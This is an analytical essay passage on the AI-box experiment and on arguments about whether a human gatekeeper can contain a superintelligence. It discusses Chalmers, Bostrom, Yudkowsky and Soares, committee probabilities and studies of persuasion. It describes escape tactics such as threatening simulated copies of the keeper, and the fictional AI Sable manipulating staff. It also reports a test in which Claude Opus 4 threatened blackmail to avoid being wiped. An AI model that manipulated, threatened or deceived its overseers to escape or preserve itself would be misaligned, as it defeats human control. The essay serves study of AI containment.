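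The best evidence against collusion is the pair of games that Yudkowsky lost. If he had been arranging his wins, it is hard to see why he would have gone on to play for thousands of dollars against people he had no arrangement with. Wallace, who beat him, told the sceptics that there were "no cheap tricks involved" and that both players had followed the spirit as well as the letter of the protocol. Wallace is a better witness than a gatekeeper who gave in, because he had no defeat to excuse. Garret asked how anyone could know that Wallace was a real person and not a persona of Yudkowsky's, a doubt that hardly any testimony could settle. Wallace could speak only for his own game, and the usual account of the first game includes no comparable statement from Russell.

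Garret later played the AI and lost. While preparing, he came up with an approach that he thought would fail if people knew about it in advance, which gave him a reason for secrecy unrelated to hiding a bribe.

Low stakes and a wish to publicise AI risk differ from the other explanations because in both cases the gatekeeper really did choose to type the words. Low stakes fit Russell's game well. He had $10 to gain and, as far as anyone knows, nobody had asked him to think about why the AI should stay in. The two refusals in the paid games and Alexei's refusal also fit this explanation, though so few games leave much uncertainty. If low stakes are the explanation, Russell's release shows that a person will go back on a confident prediction when little depends on it, which he seems not to have expected of himself.

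Another commenter in the exchange with Garret offered an explanation based on publicity. The commenter suggested that the AI player need only convince the gatekeeper that a reported release would be good for the world, because it would get people interested in the dangers of AI. Garret found this "pretty compelling" and thought that it broke no rule. It is unclear whether the July ban on real-world incentives covers such an argument, since its examples are all payments and threats. The ban was also introduced after Russell's game.

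Some of the later gatekeepers fit this explanation badly. Shulman released the AI and still favours boxing where it makes sense, so he was not an obvious person to join a campaign against it. Datawitch already believed that a superintelligence could escape, but denied writing the post as an argument against boxing. On the other hand, a wish to do some good by losing is the kind of motive that would sway a gatekeeper with $10 at stake but not one with $5,000 at stake. Simple indifference would have the same effect, so the pattern of Yudkowsky's wins and losses is not enough to distinguish the two. Yudkowsky's assurance that he never violated the spirit of the experiment counts against the explanation if he thought that arguing for the good of losing would be a violation. There is no other evidence for the first game, because Russell's reasons are in the unpublished transcript.

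## The game in arguments about containing AI

Yudkowsky played the game to discredit the plan of keeping an AI sealed until it had convinced its makers that it was safe. Russell's reasons for giving in are secret, so the case against the plan has to rest on the outcome alone:

1. Using only text, a human persuaded a confident gatekeeper to release the AI.
2. A transhuman AI would be more persuasive than a human.
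3. The keeper of a real box would not be so much harder to persuade that the AI's advantage disappears.
4. So a box that a person can open is not secure against a transhuman AI.

The conclusion depends in large part on the claim about real keepers, not only on the first two claims.

Russell's release, if it was honest, establishes the first claim. It is weaker evidence for the claim on the AI's side, that a transhuman "can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", which Yudkowsky described as "very strong". Russell's mind is a fair example if the claim is about some human minds, but one release is hardly evidence that a transhuman could take over every human mind.

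The claim about persuasiveness is close to true by definition, provided that the AI knows enough about people. Colin Hales doubted that it would know enough. In his second message to Yudkowsky in July 2002, he called the scenario "nice as a game but flawed as a potential real situation". He still thought that an AI that knew enough about people to argue its way out would already be out. He also thought that an AI raised in isolation would learn mainly about isolation and deprivation, and would become worth fearing. He preferred to have it outside from the first day, learning niceness from people, and accepted that if this failed "we all die".

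Language models have weakened the first part of this objection. They are trained on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone decides what to connect them to, so an AI could learn a great deal about people without ever leaving the box.

The modest version of the conclusion is that a box with a human keeper is not enough by itself to make a transhuman AI safe. The strong version is that boxing is useless. The modest version requires only a real chance of failure, because a keeper has to succeed every time. If the AI has a 1% chance of getting out in any one conversation (the sceptic's starting figure) and the conversations are independent, its chance of getting out at least once in a hundred conversations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

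The strong version doesn't follow, because a lock that some burglars can pick still keeps out others and slows down the rest. Anders Sandberg drew the modest conclusion in Byzantine Laser's thread. He allowed that the setup might be biased but thought the games were "a good reason not to be overconfident" about controlling smart systems. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on boxing, a box is unlikely to hold a very capable AI in the long term but may add some safety while people are developing a friendly AI.

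### Chalmers and Bostrom

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed boxing AI in a 2010 paper on the singularity, the idea that machines able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. He considered the precaution of building systems more intelligent than any human inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He concluded that this was impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe the simulated world to get anything out of it, and whatever they observe affects them.

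Chalmers thought that an AI+ that could communicate with people could presumably find many things to say that would get it access to the outside. It could describe the diseases it would cure and mention the people who would otherwise die in the coming days and months. An AI++ could understand human psychology well enough to know which messages would work. Even without a conversation, it could learn what it needed from human texts and behave in ways that made the people watching want to release it.

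Chalmers mentions the game only in a footnote, which refers readers to Yudkowsky for experiments in which humans play the AI and try to get other humans to let them out. He doesn't say who won. His argument would be just as strong if Russell had refused to let Yudkowsky out, because it depends on what a much greater intelligence could work out about people. Chalmers thinks that confining an AI++, his term for an AI far more intelligent than humans, is almost certainly impossible, but that the prospects are better with earlier systems. He also thinks that keeping an AI in a simulated world is almost certainly safer than giving it a body.

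Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, made more use of the game in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that cutting an AI off from the internet does not make it safe if people still communicate with it, since "Human beings are not secure systems". In an endnote, he reported that the AI escaped in three games out of five and added, "What a human can do, a superintelligence can do too."

That is right as long as the gatekeeper and the circumstances stay the same. A superintelligence could type the same words Yudkowsky did, but Russell knew that he was talking to a man in a chat room and that nothing would happen if he gave in. No real AI's gatekeeper will be in that position. Bostrom saw part of this difficulty and allowed that real gatekeepers might be more strongly motivated, but replied that a superintelligence "might still succeed where a human would fail". "Might" seems the right word,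 and it makes the endnote much weaker than the sentence about what a human can do.

Bostrom still recommended boxes as an extra precaution alongside other methods. His main worry about physical confinement, apart from it making the AI less useful, was that it could give people a false sense of security. He suggested that a text-only link would make manipulation slightly harder by excluding emotive sounds and images, though he pointed out that books can affect people strongly without either.

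### The game in 2025

Yudkowsky now relies on the game less than his readers might expect. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. They suggest that it could discover "reasoning illusions" that mislead people as reliably as optical illusions do, but they say their argument does not depend on this, because an AI that wants human help can pay for it. They give the example of a chatbot with an X account that received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen.

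The book also tells the story of Sable, an AI looking for a way out of its makers' computers. Sable knows which employee would feel most sympathy for a mistreated AI, and what to say to get that person to smuggle it out, but it eventually picks a different plan. The rejected plan is close to what Yudkowsky did to Russell, except that Sable would choose its own gatekeeper.

A footnote to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page in the book's online supplement, mentions the game. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people often take their case against boxing to be about manipulating a paranoid gatekeeper. They think a smart enough AI probably could do this, but their point is more general. They argue that computers buried under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe but useless. If the AI may talk to one person, Alice, and she uses its advice to build technology she doesn't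 fully understand, the AI can act in the physical world through her.

This argument combines Fabulich's space heater with Vinge's helpful prisoner. It is better than the argument from the game because it works even if Alice would never agree to open the box. But the game cannot support it, because Alice never decides to release anything, and an AI player who escaped through her would lose under the July 2002 rules.

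Yudkowsky and Soares add that the dispute now seems "rather quaint", because developers connect their AIs to the internet and let them run code. If they are right, persuading a keeper is now one of the less likely ways for an AI to get out.

### How the details changed

The footnote in the supplement also describes the bet differently from Yudkowsky's 2002 account. In the footnote, he writes that he staked nothing against the gatekeeper's $20, and that the gatekeeper lost and paid. In the 2002 account, he would have paid $10 to Russell or $20 to McFadzean if they had kept the AI in. Gatekeepers did risk their own money in the later games, but the stakes were thousands of dollars. The incentive is much the same in both versions, since giving in leaves a gatekeeper $20 worse off, though the defeat is more striking when the gatekeeper hands over his own money.

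Bostrom's endnote has smaller mistakes. He writes that the AI had two hours to persuade the gatekeeper, but two hours was the minimum time the gatekeeper had to listen. He also cites Yudkowsky's 2002 page for the result of five games, although that page lists two.

Journalists have gone further. In The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (2025), someone had warned the gatekeepers that the AI was dangerous to humanity, and the AI had "only two hours" and nothing of value to offer. The known terms of the first game include no such warning, and an AI player could offer anything he liked within the story. All three changes make the gatekeepers' surrender more impressive. The warning matters most, because it answers Finney's 2002 question about what the gatekeepers imagined would happen if they changed their minds.

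Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation* has the opposite fault. It presents the game as a thought experiment in which someone talks to a real superintelligence for five hours, and doesn't mention that anyone has played it. The last part of the article describes one possible tactic, in which the AI says that it has created a trillion simulated people who are all having this same conversation, and that it will reward those who open the box and torment those who refuse. The keeper has to conclude that he is almost certainly one of them. Nothing in the public record connects this tactic with Russell's game, though a reader could easily conclude that this is how the AI wins.

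### Real keepers, several keepers and other layers

People who still want to box an AI usually start from Bostrom's remark about motivation. A keeper who believed that opening the box could kill everyone would surely resist harder than a man with $10 at stake. However, Russell would have lost nothing by refusing, whereas a real keeper who refused to release a friendly AI would let people die whom it could have saved. Chalmers's AI+ would be sure to point this out. Higher stakes make it worse to confine a friendly AI as well as to release a dangerous one, so they do not simply favour the keeper.

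The makers could also divide the decision among several people. Yudkowsky's page lists committees as a possible variant, but the standard game has one gatekeeper. Suppose three gatekeepers decide independently, and each would give in with probability 0.6, the release rate in Yudkowsky's five games. The chance of release is 0.6³, or about 22%, if all three have to agree, and 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, if any one of them can open the box alone.

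Sharing the decision therefore helps only if nobody can release the AI alone, including people who were never supposed to have a say. Yudkowsky mentions a night janitor with a cellphone, whom a real AI might persuade if security were lax enough, but the July rules don't include the janitor.

A committee also gives less protection against a better persuader, so it looks like a good defence against a human-level AI but a doubtful one against a transhuman. If the AI had a 95% chance of persuading each of three keepers independently, it would have about an 86% chance of persuading all three. The real chance is probably higher, because keepers who work together tend to share an outlook. An argument that moves one may well move the others, and a keeper who has changed his mind will probably lobby his colleagues.

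Kraus (2025) makes a broader case for layered safeguards in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Sable, the AI in the book's scenario, gets past one obstacle after another, and Kraus treats each as a place where people could have made its escape harder. Better security might have kept it from stealing a copy of itself. Cheap, fast language models could have read its memories and messages for signs of malice. Kraus does not discuss the game, but a human gatekeeper would be one such obstacle among many, and the AI would have to get past the others too.

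Bostrom warned that layered safeguards can still fail, just as a leaky bucket inside another leaky bucket still leaks, and he advised designers to work on each safeguard as if it were the only one. The comparison is a little unfair, because two leaky buckets lose water more slowly than one, and the delay may give someone time to notice. How long layers would delay a transhuman AI depends on whether the same ability gets it through all of them. Skill at deceiving people could get it past the keeper, his supervisor and whoever reads the monitor's reports, but it would not break encryption.

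### A keeper who has to judge

The makers of a boxed AI plan to open the box eventually, and they appoint a keeper because they expect some evidence to persuade him to open it. If nothing could persuade him, they wouldn't need a keeper. Much of the confidence in boxes comes from the keeper's freedom to refuse, which Russell also had, but an unfriendly AI will try to produce the same evidence that would persuade him.

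A short calculation shows how bad the keeper's position could be. Let *p* be his initial probability that the AI is friendly, and suppose a friendly AI always passes his test. Let *q* be the probability that an unfriendly AI can fake a pass. After a pass, the keeper should believe the AI is friendly with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). If he starts at 50%, the results are as follows.

| Chance that an unfriendly AI can fake a pass | Keeper's confidence after a pass |
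|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

The better the AI is at deception, the less the keeper learns by talking to it. If it can fake anything, he learns nothing, and his best policy is to refuse whatever it says. That keeps the AI contained, but it also gives up the original plan of using a conversation to decide whether to release it. This seems to be the strongest objection to that plan, and it would hold even if Russell had not given in.

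The makers could instead decide never to release the AI and only to use its answers. The keeper then has to judge the answers, which puts him back in Alice's position. Bostrom considered limiting the AI to yes or no, which leaves very little room for persuasion. But he noted that a keeper who asked enough questions could get a complete computer program that way, one binary digit at a time. This limit therefore protects the keeper only if he also chooses his questions carefully.

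### Measured persuasion

When Russell played, no machine could have taken Yudkowsky's part, so the claim that an AI would be more persuasive than a human was a prediction. Researchers can now test it. In *Import AI 414*, Clark (2025) describes an experiment in which a large international group compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders at leading people toward correct or false answers to quiz questions. The model did better than the humans at both. Clark considers this better evidence than many earlier studies, which in effect tested whether an AI could write as well as a person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations behind the best models of late 2026.

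The result for false answers is more relevant, since a hostile AI that wants to leave its box has to argue falsely that it is safe. The experiment gives the claim about persuasiveness some support that the game could not, because a human played the AI in the game.

Changing a quiz answer is very different from breaking a declared commitment. People who are unsure of an answer have good reason to listen to someone who may know better, and switching doesn't embarrass them. Russell had said beforehand that he could not imagine giving in, and he needed no knowledge to keep refusing. An average over many people also doesn't show whether a model could persuade a particular keeper. A model could beat human persuaders by winning over more undecided people without moving any determined ones. It could also have a small average effect and still persuade a few people completely, one of whom might be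 the keeper.

A closer test would have a model play the AI. The gatekeepers would first publicly defend their commitment to keep it contained, as Finney suggested, and would earn a substantial sum if they didn't release it. The experimenters would count the releases and could publish the transcripts.

Outside experiments, chatbots have already persuaded people to act. The Spectator reports that one called Big Sis Billie convinced an elderly man from New Jersey to set out for New York City to meet her. He fell while rushing for his train and died three days later. Unlike Russell, he had not resolved to refuse, but he did more than change his opinion.

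A model can also pressure people without trying to convince them. In a test that The Spectator describes, Claude Opus 4 learned that its servers would be wiped that afternoon, found planted emails about an executive's affair, and threatened to expose him. The July rules forbid an AI player to use real threats against the person playing the gatekeeper, so a gatekeeper who had trained only on the game would have no practice resisting such threats.
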